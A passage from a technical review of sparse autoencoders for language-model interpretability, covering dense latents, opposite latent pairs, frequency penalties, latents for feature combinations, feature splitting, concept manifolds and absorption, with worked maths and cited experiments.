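In that layer, nullspace latents made up 40% of the dense latents and alphabet latents 20%. But passing a test doesn't explain what a latent does. Removing some of the nullspace latents had a negligible effect on entropy, and the role of those latents is unknown. The principal-component latents are even less understood, because Sun and colleagues identified the direction they reconstruct but not what it means.

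#### Latents that seem to change meaning

Context-binding latents fire on long runs of tokens, and their meaning can seem obvious within one text but change in another. In one text, a latent from layer 12 fired on facts about a casino while its partner fired on a search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents fired on healthcare and on a press conference. When a language model had to explain one of these latents, its explanations were specific if the passages came from a single text but vague if they came from different texts.

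Sun and colleagues suggest that these latents work like registers, which hold whichever idea is active at the moment. They tested this by steering, which means changing an activation while the model writes:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens and collected phrases from it on which each latent of a pair had fired for at least five tokens in a row.
2. They let the model continue the text without interference, and asked a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the continuation was more like the first latent's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.
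3. They removed the pair's directions from the activations and added one latent's direction back, at twice the strength it had reached in that text. They did this for each latent in turn.
4. They counted how often steering changed Gemini's verdict, and what share of the changes went the intended way.

For two of the pairs, 76.5% and 81.5% of the changes were in the intended direction, compared with the roughly half we would expect if steering had no consistent effect. For the 11 pairs reported, the judge rated 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when it compared them with phrases from the same text. When the phrases came from other texts, it rated 53% to 80% unclear.

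The second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a continuation of a text about a casino will resemble other phrases about that casino more than phrases about healthcare, regardless of what any latent does. The direction of the changes is harder to dismiss, though the published pairs were the highest-scoring ones. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that each latent has a single abstract meaning that nobody has put into words.

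They report that they explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they studied mainly one model, with one dictionary size and one level of sparsity per layer. So the second premise is false as a general claim, but it may still be true of many dense latents.

### Whether they are artefacts of training

The training procedure can produce latents that fire too often. When Marks and Mueller replaced the L1 penalty with one based on entropy, the latents either died or fired on nearly every input. They also speculated, with very low confidence, that resampling might explain the frequently firing latents in their main dictionaries, because latents tended to fire very often just after being resampled and the last resampling came only 10,000 steps before training ended.

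The best evidence about dense latents in current designs comes from a retraining experiment. Sun and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, meaning all the directions those latents can produce in combination. They set that part of each activation to zero and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, which learned almost no dense latents. In a control run, they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, and many more dense latents formed. The results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. In the original runs, the number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 steps, so longer training would not have got rid of them.

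If autoencoders produced dense latents whatever their input, new ones should have appeared after the subspace was removed, as Nanda's ultralow cluster re-formed around a new direction after he ruled out the old one. Dense latents therefore depend on something specific in the network's activations. But a dense latent doesn't necessarily represent a single feature. Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of several sparse features, and removing the subspace would have eliminated these mixtures too.

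#### Opposite pairs

Most very frequent latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each latent the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

where $w$ is an encoder direction and $d$ a decoder direction. For an exactly opposite pair, both cosines are −1 and the score is 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers found no such duplicates. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2, and in both TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders.

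Some high-frequency latents come in pairs, likely because a latent's activation cannot be negative. If a signal varies above and below a typical level, one latent can represent the values above it and another the values below. A 2025 workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that the two latents in a pair never fire on the same token.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves when this split is the best solution for an autoencoder that encodes a single number $x$ per token under an L1 penalty. If the penalty is weak enough for reconstruction to be almost perfect, the latents make up the difference between $x$ and the decoder's constant offset $b$. The penalty is then proportional to the average of $|x - b|$, which is smallest when $b$ is the median of $x$.

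If $x$ is at its lowest value on more than half of tokens, that value is the median, and one latent is enough because all other values are above it. If $x$ is above its lowest value on more than half of tokens, it normally has values on both sides of the median, and the best solution has two opposite latents. More than two are never needed, even if a few values are extreme. Because the offset is the median, neither latent fires on more than half of tokens. This fits the 10% to 50% range that researchers usually report for dense latents.

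The theory doesn't cover L0 penalties or the limits of a real encoder. But Dorrell notes that the pairs disappear in autoencoders whose latents can be negative, which suggests that the pairing comes from the method even when the density comes from the network. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this idea to replace each opposite pair with one latent that can take either sign, and demonstrates it on artificial data. Such a latent would fire more often than either of the two it replaced. For example, two latents that each fire on 40% of tokens, and never together, would become one that fires on 80%. The dictionary would be simpler but would do worse on the frequency criterion.

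#### Stable subspaces and unstable latents

The workshop paper also reports that autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. To see why this might happen, suppose a network represents position in the text and uncertainty about the next token along two perpendicular directions, and both signals are well away from zero on nearly every token. An autoencoder with one pair of opposite latents for each signal has about two of these latents active per token. Rotating both pairs by 45 degrees makes each latent respond to a mixture of position and uncertainty. The reconstruction is just as good and about two latents are still active per token, so an L0 penalty doesn't favor the meaningful version.

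When a token contains only one of two rare features, representing it takes one latent if the directions are correct and two if they are rotated. Sparsity therefore favours the correct directions for rare features, but it gives almost no guidance for dense ones. So some dense latents may be hard to interpret because they are arbitrary mixtures of signals that would each make sense alone. Sun and colleagues raise this possibility and note that their sentence-position and paragraph-position latents were hard to tell apart.

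Latents that fire rarely can also be unstable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders across many starting points, models and dictionary sizes. They also found that unstable latents lay in reproducible subspaces, but most of these latents fired rarely and responded to surface forms, and each had little effect on the model.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes a more extreme case. Some language models produce enormous values on certain tokens, often the first in a text, and in the middle layers these can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. TopK autoencoders reconstructed this direction from a different set of partly aligned latents in each run. As a result, the latents whose removal most damaged the model's predictions were the least reproducible. In the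 five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 latents with the largest effect had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents.

These latents are not always dense. In Llama 3.1 8B, they fired almost only on the first token. But the cause is similar, because the sparsity constraint again allows several equally good solutions. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty on the size of the activations in GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents with a counterpart rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

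In Gemma 2 2B, where variance is less concentrated, two latents closely followed the dominant direction and reappeared in every run. They may correspond to the pair of opposite latents that Sun and colleagues found along the first principal component. If so, some dense latents are individually reproducible, not only the subspace they span.

### Whether to remove them

The crudest way to remove frequent latents is to delete them after training. Marks deleted the 2,041 latents with frequencies above 3.8% from the layer 3 dictionary for Pythia-70M, which cut L0 from 175 to just under 40. The share of the layer's contribution that the autoencoder recovered fell from 90.2% to 77.9%, a smaller drop than the one to about 72% he had predicted. A wider dictionary that reached the same L0 through a stronger penalty recovered 76.5%, although its squared error was lower.

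Marks inferred that the frequent latents helped mainly with parts of the activations the model uses little. The results partly support this, since three-quarters of the firings accounted for only about an eighth of what the dictionary recovered. But a drop of 12 percentage points is not trivial, and a latent can matter in some situations without affecting the average prediction much.

Smith and colleagues tried to prevent dense latents with a quadratic-frequency penalty. They compared it with standard JumpReLU, TopK and Gated autoencoders, using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty largely eliminated dense latents and did not noticeably change the rest of the frequency histogram. At a given L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with standard JumpReLU but still compared well with TopK and Gated. This partly addresses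 an earlier suspicion by Rajamanoharan and colleagues that dense latents might account for all of JumpReLU's advantage over Gated autoencoders.

When the team weighted each latent's interpretability score by how often it fired, autoencoders trained with the new penalty tended to score better than standard JumpReLU ones, although Gated autoencoders scored best at low L0. The team was unsure whether the penalty was an improvement. They had not tested it on tasks such as steering, and they thought some dense latents might be legitimate and others not, in which case a penalty based on frequency alone would suppress the legitimate ones too.

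They also worried that the penalty might only split one opaque latent into several. Such a split does lower the penalty. With $p_0$ at 10%, a latent that fires on half of all tokens adds 3.0 to the penalty. If ten latents with the same decoder direction divide those tokens equally, each fires on 5%, and together they add only 0.75. The reconstruction and L0 stay the same, but there are now ten unexplained latents instead of one. Smith and colleagues note that this could be happening in Gated autoencoders too. That would fit the earlier counts, in which Gated autoencoders had few latents above 10% but many above 1%.

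Frequency weighting partly protects against being misled by this, because the weighted average does not change if all ten pieces are as hard to interpret as the original. But each piece fires on a narrower range of text, which might make its firing easier for a language model to predict. The score could then rise even though nobody understands the underlying signal any better.

#### The objection that the penalty is ad hoc

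A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the penalty lacked a principled basis. Frequent latents might be the axes of a dense subspace or of a multidimensional feature, and such axes would look uninterpretable at a glance. Splitting them could move the dictionary further from the network's real features even as interpretability scores improved. The commenter also saw no reason for the spread of frequencies to matter, whereas the usual sparsity loss at least relates to finding the shortest description of the activations.

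A member of the team agreed that something like this could be going wrong, but defended ad hoc *training* methods, saying that they often work surprisingly well in machine learning as long as the evaluation measures what people care about. The commenter replied that automated interpretability scores do not reliably measure this.

The objection is stronger than the commenter made it. Suppose we want to record which latents fire on each token as briefly as possible. If latents fire independently, one with frequency $p$ needs an average of

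$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per token. In the even autoencoder from the earlier example, 1,000 latents at 1% need about 81 bits. In the uneven one, the ten dense latents need one bit each and the other 990 need about 45 bits together, for a total of 55. The number of activation strengths to record is ten on average in both cases. So the shortest description favours the uneven dictionary, and the quadratic term pushes the other way.

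This does not prove that the penalty is harmful, because a short description is not necessarily an understandable one. But it means that only the penalty's results can justify it, and the main evidence for those results is a score that can be as high for a random network as for a trained one.

DeepMind adopted a version of it anyway. McDougall and colleagues trained the *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries with a main penalty that steers L0 towards a target $L_0^{\star}$, proportional to

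$$(L_0 - L_0^{\star})^2.$$

That penalty still depends only on the mean frequency, so they added a second penalty on high-frequency latents. Finding few dense latents in these dictionaries therefore doesn't show that Gemma 3 has few dense signals.

#### Giving dense signals a separate place

Another option is to represent dense signals outside the sparse code. Delisle and Tan find the direction with the most variance, subtract it from every activation, train the autoencoder on the remainder, and add the direction back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important latents with a counterpart in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error in the rest of the activation fell by up to 33.9%, partly because the autoencoder no longer had to use latents to represent the dominant direction. In three of the models, it had been using about 63 of its 64 active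 latents for that direction on tokens with massive activations.

This method handles only one of the dense subspace's many directions, and leaves that direction unexplained. But it keeps a signal that the network uses, without splitting it among latents that appear sparse. Sun and colleagues suggest a broader version, in which an autoencoder would reserve part of its capacity for dense subspaces.

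### Which dense latents break the ideal

The latents for sentence position and meaningful words differ from the semi-local ideal only in how often they fire. Each has one meaning and can combine with other latents. They would fail a frequency limit because sentences and nouns are common. The dense alphabet latents are similar, except that they concern the model's next token instead of the input.

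The latents linked to entropy fit the ideal less well because they measure how uncertain the network is rather than representing any part of the text. This is a shortcoming of the ideal, since the network appears to use this signal to adjust its predictions and an accurate dictionary should include it.

If Sun and colleagues are right about the context-binding latents, a person cannot understand them without knowing the rest of the text, which is a more serious fault than firing too often. But the latents would still correctly represent how the network keeps track of ideas, so removing them to tidy the dictionary would make it less faithful to the network.

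The clearest faults of the method are latents that mix several dense signals at an arbitrary angle and latents that combine unrelated sparse features. Pairs of latents that point in opposite directions are a milder fault, since a person can recognise the two halves and read them as one signal. Most dense latents are unexplained, and it is not known how many of these are arbitrary mixtures and how many represent real signals. Firing frequency cannot distinguish the two, because a latent for sentence position and an arbitrary mixture could both fire on 40% of tokens.

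## Latents that stand for combinations instead of parts

A latent can have a clear meaning and fire at a moderate rate but still stand for a combination of parts of the input. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for the word "the", including more than a hundred in one dictionary, each firing on it in a different kind of text, such as physics or mathematics. They saw the same pattern for "a", "of" and full stops. A latent for "the" in physics is easy to describe, but it stands for a word together with a topic, much as a unit in Thorpe's local code stands for a red circle. In a semi-local code, a latent for "the" would fire alongside a latent for physics.

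Some combinations of word and context should have their own latent. For example, the German article "die" and the English verb "die" share only their spelling. But "the" means the same thing in physics and mathematics, and Bricken and colleagues did not expect to find so many latents for it.

They considered two explanations. The network might represent the word and the topic separately, while the sparsity penalty pushes the autoencoder to merge them. In that case, better training methods could recover the parts. Or the network itself might have a direction for the combination, because this improves its predictions. They thought the second explanation was probably true to some extent.

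Their argument is about the scores that the network gives to possible next words. The difference between two words' scores sets the odds between them. If "the" and physics each had a direction that added a fixed amount to each word's score, "the" would change the odds of "Lagrangian" against "therefore" by the same factor in a physics paper as in a recipe. A separate direction for "the" in physics can raise the score of "Lagrangian" for that combination alone, which can make the predictions sharper.

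The latents' measured effects are consistent with the second explanation but don't establish it. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose raised the scores of general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In a larger dictionary, a latent for "the" in machine learning text raised "dataset" and "classifier", and one for "the" in field theory raised "gauge" and "Lagrangian". But a decoder direction that was just the sum of "the" and "field theory" would also raise "Lagrangian", so evidence for the second explanation would have to show an effect that differs from that sum. The argument is strongest for the one-layer model these latents came from, whose neurons act almost directly on the word scores. A deeper network could keep the word and the topic separate in one layer and combine them in a later one.

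### Why the penalty favours combinations

Suppose a network represents two parts by perpendicular directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, each of length 1, and both are present at strength 1. The activation vector is then $d_1 + d_2$. Two separate latents can reconstruct it, but so can one latent that points halfway between them:

$$d_1 + d_2 = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{d_1 + d_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The fraction is a direction of length 1, and $\sqrt{2}$ is the latent's activation.

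| | Two separate latents | One combined latent |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| L1 (sum of activations) | 2 | 1.41 |

L0 and L1 penalties both favour a combined latent over separate latents for its parts, and the advantage grows with the number of parts. For $k$ parts, combining them reduces L0 from $k$ to 1 and L1 from $k$ to $\sqrt{k}$. A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty, but it limits how many latents can be active on each token, so using a combined latent leaves room for others.

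The width of the dictionary limits how far this can go. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of three colours and three shapes, which need six latents as parts and nine as combinations. A latent used for a combination is also unavailable for anything else. Suppose the dictionary already has latents for both parts, and the combination occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens. Under an L0 penalty with coefficient $\lambda$, adding a combined latent saves $\lambda p$ per token on average. If the new latent instead represented a missing concept of strength 1 that occurs on a fraction $q$ of tokens, it would remove an error of 1 each time at a cost of $\lambda$. The combination is the better use of the latent when

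$$\lambda p > q(1-\lambda).$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the combination has to be more than nine times as common as the missing concept. As a dictionary gets wider, the concepts it still lacks get rarer, so more combinations meet this condition. Wider dictionaries would therefore contain more latents such as "the" in physics, even if the network represented only the parts.

It also matters how often the parts occur apart. Suppose there is room for only two latents. They could represent A and B separately, or one could represent A alone and the other A and B together. The second arrangement lowers the loss by $\lambda$ whenever A and B occur together. But when B occurs without A, the closest available direction is the combined one, which leaves an error of ½. The second arrangement is therefore better only if B occurs alone less than $2\lambda$ times as often as it occurs with A, which is a fifth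 as often if $\lambda$ is 0.1. The latent for A then doesn't activate when B is present, which is a case of absorption.

One critic of sparse autoencoders illustrated the problem with an imaginary network that draws animals. Its later layers use fifty numbers that represent attributes such as furriness, size and tail length. An autoencoder trained on those layers would probably learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant" and, if it were larger, "fat giraffe". Yet nothing in those layers depends on the concept of a giraffe. Setting the fifty numbers to suitable values could produce a drawing of a unicorn, even if the network had never seen one. Someone who looked only at the latents would miss that the network draws each animal from these fifty attributes.

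Another participant in that discussion replied that language models perform a huge number of tasks but only a few at once. An autoencoder with a limited number of latents might use fifty that fire together for drawing animals, because a thousand latents for individual animals would leave too few for other tasks. This is a good reason to expect some latents to still stand for parts, but it depends on latents being scarce, so it should weaken as dictionaries grow.

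### Composed features in a toy model

A 2024 experiment tested whether autoencoders learn combinations when the parts are known. Each input contained one feature from each of two pairs, such as red or blue and circle or square, with strengths between 0 and 1. A tiny network compressed these inputs to two dimensions and placed the members of each pair at opposite ends of an axis. For example, red might point right and blue left, while circle pointed up and square down. The researchers then trained autoencoders on the two-dimensional activations.

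When colour and shape always had equal strengths, the autoencoders mostly learned diagonal directions such as "red circle". Only one of the five shown learned even one original feature. When the strengths were independent, they learned the diagonals even more cleanly, across nearly all the training settings. Adding a penalty for overly similar decoder directions made no difference.

Commenters disputed whether this was a failure. The autoencoder receives only points in a plane, with no information about which axes the researchers intended. When the strengths are equal, every point lies exactly on a diagonal, so the diagonals are the natural description. One commenter called the result a success. One of the researchers conceded that this first dataset did not really contain the features they had intended, but he thought that a method for finding a network's underlying features ought to recover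 the known ones.

The commenters are right when the strengths are equal. When the strengths are independent, the points fill a square and the result depends on the penalty. Reconstructing the points from the original four directions gives an average L1 norm of 1, compared with about 0.94 for the four diagonals, so an L1 penalty slightly favours the combinations. Both sets use two latents on almost every input, so an L0 penalty would favour neither.

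In a third version, three-quarters of the inputs contained only one feature. The original directions then have the lower average L1, about 0.63 against 0.77, so four latents should learn them. More of the autoencoders did learn them, but not reliably. The problem here seems to be the training, which failed to find the best solution to its own objective. One commenter suspected that autoencoders with so few dimensions easily get stuck, and another noted that some settings had recovered the original features in an earlier experiment with many more features.

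### Feature splitting

In real networks nobody knows the parts in advance, but we can compare dictionaries of different widths. Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary of 512 latents, in which one latent fired on every token of base64 text. A dictionary of 4,096 latents had three for base64, and one of 16,384 had many more. They named this pattern "feature splitting".

Two of the three latents were easy to tell apart, since one fired more on letters and the other more on digits. The third had no obvious rule, but the researchers noticed that it fired strongly on the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. They then decoded the passages on which each latent fired most strongly and found ordinary readable text only in the third latent's passages.

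In this case at least, splitting also revealed a distinction that the network already used. The network's tokeniser merges neighbouring digits into one token, so one token of digits never directly follows another. Accordingly, the digit latent supported digits as the next token much less than the letter latent did.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an autoencoder with unlimited width would return an ideal set of "true features". Many of these would form tight clusters of similar directions, and a small dictionary would cover each cluster with one broader latent. If so, the exact width would not matter much, because a small dictionary would summarize a large one. The conjecture could also explain some odd latents in their smallest dictionary, such as one that fired on the token "P" at the start of any word. Their larger dictionaries had many latents for "P" in different contexts, each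 with its own effect on the next token.

But the splitting was more complicated than a tree, because latents from a small dictionary could merge as well as split to form the latents of a larger one. We would expect merging if the larger dictionary were building combinations. "Digit in base64" is a combination of "digit" and "base64", and the sparsity penalty would favor a latent for it even if the network represented the two separately.

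### Breaking latents into smaller parts

Leask and colleagues tested whether autoencoders could find canonical units, their term for a set that is unique, complete and atomic (its units cannot be divided further). To test completeness, they moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured the change in reconstruction error. They worked mainly with eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents.

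Some of the transferred latents lowered the error, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something. Others raised it because they duplicated what was already there. These were useful only as replacements for similar latents in the smaller dictionary, and swapping them in usually reduced L0. Some of these replacements resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents at once, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

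To test whether latents were atomic, the researchers trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. Its training data were the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, and it had to rebuild each from an average of four out of 2,304 "meta-latents". The results were often easy to read:

| Latent | Some of its meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, words starting with a capital E |
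| Rugby | Sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

A language model given only the explanations of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent out of five in 73% of 1,000 cases, against 20% for guessing. The wrong options were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough. The meta-latents also closely resembled latents from an ordinary dictionary of about the same size, which is better evidence that the original latents combine simpler parts. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the nearest ones from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse.

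Still, the meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the remaining variance must matter, because "scientist", "famous" and "German" describe Max Planck as well as Einstein, and a network that can tell them apart must represent something specific to each. So the Einstein latent is partly a combination and may also contain a part specific to Einstein. We have no more reason to treat the meta-latents as the final units, since their number was also a choice, and a meta-SAE of another size might divide the Einstein latent differently.

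Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary width gives a unique and complete set of atomic units, and advised researchers to try several widths and keep whichever suits the task. Their evidence, from two fairly small language models, weighs against the hope that a wide enough dictionary would produce such a set, but they left open whether canonical units exist.

*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) tried to prevent decomposable latents during training. It penalizes the main autoencoder for every decoder direction that a small meta-SAE, trained alongside it, can easily rebuild. On GPT-2 large, this reduced the average correlation between the firings of different latents by 7.5%. The mean automated interpretability score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their counterparts in an ordinary autoencoder. The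 squared reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. A stronger penalty made the correlations worse.

Levinson's own examples show that "atomic" is hard to define. The ordinary autoencoder had one latent for the word "too" (score 0.73). The penalised one had a latent for "too" meaning "also" (0.17) and another for "too" meaning "excessively" (0.68), which fired mainly in contexts of regret or bad outcomes. Separating the two senses is an improvement, but the second latent still combines a word with a context, much like a latent for "the" in physics. Levinson also accepts that a latent for Einstein may be a good use of the dictionary, even though it can be decomposed.

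### Concepts that vary continuously

Splitting may also continue without end because some concepts have no separate parts. Colour shades from red through orange to yellow, and the days of the week form a cycle. A network may represent such a concept as a curve or surface in several dimensions, called a feature manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found curves of this kind for days, ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers gradually moved the activation from the average position for "Wednesday" to the one for "Thursday", the model's answers also changed smoothly, so the curve affects what the model does.

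Bricken and colleagues had already suggested that manifolds might explain the continued splitting. The incentive is the same one that favours combinations. Take points on a circle of radius 1 and latents spaced evenly around it. Four latents can reconstruct every point, but a point halfway between two of them needs both, at a total activation of 1.41. A new latent pointing straight at it would need only 1. If the two nearest latents always reconstruct the point exactly, the average L1 with $n$ latents is

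$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n},$$

which is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. Each addition helps a little, and none of the numbers is the right one.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out what this could do to a large dictionary. They assumed that the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ latents. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the width $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

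$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)},$$

because further latents for the common manifolds lower the loss more than latents for rare features would. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as wide represents only about five times as many features. In one simulation, a single very common manifold took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million represented only 3 million features.

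Nobody knows the real values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and Michaud and colleagues found evidence that the problem may not arise. When the points on their artificial manifolds also varied in strength, so that a circle became a ring, extra latents stopped helping the autoencoders after about two per dimension. These two were probably pairs of opposite latents, like the ones that represent many dense signals. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, they also found few of the nearly parallel decoder directions that fine splitting would produce. In one dictionary, the most nearly parallel pairs each contained a dead latent, so these pairs were probably left over from training.

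Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways a dictionary could represent a manifold well. A small group of latents could span all of it, with the same latents active at every point. Or many latents could tile it, each firing on one stretch, such as orange on a manifold of colors. In artificial data with 512 latents, the first arrangement worked best with about four latents active at a time. With many more active, redundant latents fired together. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution, where some stretches of a manifold have several overlapping latents and others are divided into very small pieces.

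Neither arrangement fits the semi-local ideal well. In a group that spans the manifold, a latent may have no meaning without the others, as in a dense code. A tile has a recognisable meaning, but its boundaries may differ between training runs. Bhalla and colleagues therefore recommend looking for groups of latents instead of interpreting each one separately. They find these groups by measuring which latents tend to fire together and which tend not to. On this view, finding a latent for a narrow range of reddish oranges does not show that the network has a special concept for that range.

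### What each design can find

Whether a latent can isolate one stretch of a manifold depends on its encoder. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires wherever a weighted sum of the activation's components exceeds a threshold, that is, on one side of a flat boundary. Such a boundary can cut off a short arc of a circle, but not of a ring, where the radius varies, because a boundary that includes weak orange also includes strong reds and yellows. This is a likely reason tiling stopped in Michaud and colleagues' second experiment. They tested only ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, so the result may not carry over to TopK, where whether a latent fires also depends on the other latents and the boundaries are more flexible.

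Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general argument. For a latent to have one meaning, the region where it fires must match the region that the concept occupies. The design of the encoder restricts the shape of the first region, so each design can give a clean latent only to concepts of a suitable shape:

| Design | What it assumes about concepts |
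|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | Concepts differ in angle, and all need the same number of dimensions |

To test the first row, they made clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. A straight line could separate an outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one. They scored the best latents by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect latent. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders reached 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. To test the second row, they made five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions each. TopK autoencoders explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when they used more active latents than the cluster had dimensions.

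They then designed an autoencoder, SpaDE, to handle both cases. Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space, and fires when the model's activation is close enough to its prototype compared with the others. The latents' activations always add up to 1. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster, and also did best on a small language model trained on an artificial grammar and on the vision model DINOv2.

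These results show that designs differ in which concepts a single latent can isolate, but they are weaker evidence that SpaDE is better at finding parts. All the concepts were mutually exclusive, such as noun or verb, or church or petrol pump, so each input belonged to one cluster. A local code works perfectly on such data. A latent that fires near one point in activation space is well suited to "red circle", but "red" covers many points that are far apart. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address overlapping concepts and that SpaDE's latents can become too specialised. Showing that a design can recover both clusters and parts would require testing it on data that contain both.

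### Whether sets of latents compose

If a dictionary contains many latents for combinations, the latents for a phrase should be hard to predict from the latents for its words. In an August 2026 experiment by Bolik and colleagues, 20% to 60% of a noun's latents disappeared when adjectives came before it, as we might expect from such a dictionary. For example, a latent for "coloured tool" could replace a latent for "tool" when "shovel" becomes "yellow shovel".

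Bolik and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause. Some of their autoencoders were Matryoshka autoencoders, which train several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself, so the broad latents must work without the specific ones. This should reduce takeovers, but the losses were about the same as in other designs. The comparison is imperfect because the Matryoshka dictionaries were all for Gemma 3 models, while the other designs were for GPT-2, Llama and Mistral. The researchers also considered interference, in which the adjective's direction overlaps slightly with a noun latent and pushes it below its threshold, but they judged the losses too large for interference alone to explain. The lost latents had slightly lower interpretability scores than those that stayed, so some of them may never have stood for a clear property of the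 noun.

The toy model in which latents did compose leaves this question open. In that model, each feature was present on 20% of inputs, independently of the rest. Bolik and colleagues compared the latents active for a pair of features with all the latents active for either feature alone. In their smaller tests, the overlap was typically between 0.8 and 1, where 1 is perfect. In larger tests, with up to 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the overlap was poor for dictionaries with few latents and rose sharply as the number of latents approached the number of features. But because the features were independent, no pair was much more common than any other, and there were far too many pairs to give each a latent, so learning combinations would have helped the autoencoder little. In real text, some combinations are especially common, such as "the" in physics, which gives autoencoders an incentive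 to learn combinations that was missing from this toy model.

The same team also tested whether sets of latents match human categories, using classic psychology ratings of how typical each member of a category is. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. If latents stood for parts such as "has wings" and "flies", a robin should share more of them with "bird" than a penguin does. In most categories, the number of shared latents had almost no correlation with the human ratings. The original activation vectors don't reflect typicality either, so the network may not represent it in this way. Grouping words by shared latents also recovered the human categories no better than comparing the original vectors did.

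Sets of latents are more predictable in their effects on the model's output. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* covers 18 combinations of three language models and six simple tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. For each prompt, Ma, Mei and Sala took the 16 most active latents, kept random subsets of them, and measured how the output changed. If $g(S)$ is the result of keeping subset $S$, and $a(S)$ is the best prediction from adding up separate effects, the share of the variation that addition fails to explain is

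$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\text{average of } \left(g(S) - a(S)\right)^2}{\text{variance of } g(S)}.$$

For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share was only about 2%. Replacing the 16 contributions with rotated mixtures of them, which covered the same subspace and had the same total, raised it to 12%. The unexplained share was higher for the mixtures in all 18 settings. The learned latents are therefore better units for predicting behaviour than arbitrary directions in the same space.

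Some interaction remained in all 18 settings, because allowing for the joint effects of pairs improved the ranking of subsets in every one. The rankings were usually already good, and the average rank correlation rose from 0.978 to 0.996. The gain was larger for steering a model on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, where the correlation rose from 0.587 to 0.779.

These results are compatible with the losses that Bolik and colleagues measured, because Ma, Mei and Sala kept the text fixed and switched off active latents, while Bolik and colleagues changed the text and recorded which latents became active. Additive effects also don't show that the latents stand for parts. If a network treated "the" in physics differently from the sum of "the" and physics, a single latent for the combination would contain that interaction, making the effects of the remaining latents look more additive.

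## General latents with gaps: absorption

A general latent can fail to fire on an input that also has a more specific latent. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should fire on "short", but often only the second does, and it also supplies the information that the word starts with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

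### Words that start with S

The main example comes from a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most of these words but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short" and a linear probe on the activation vector detects the S.

The same dictionary has a latent for "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

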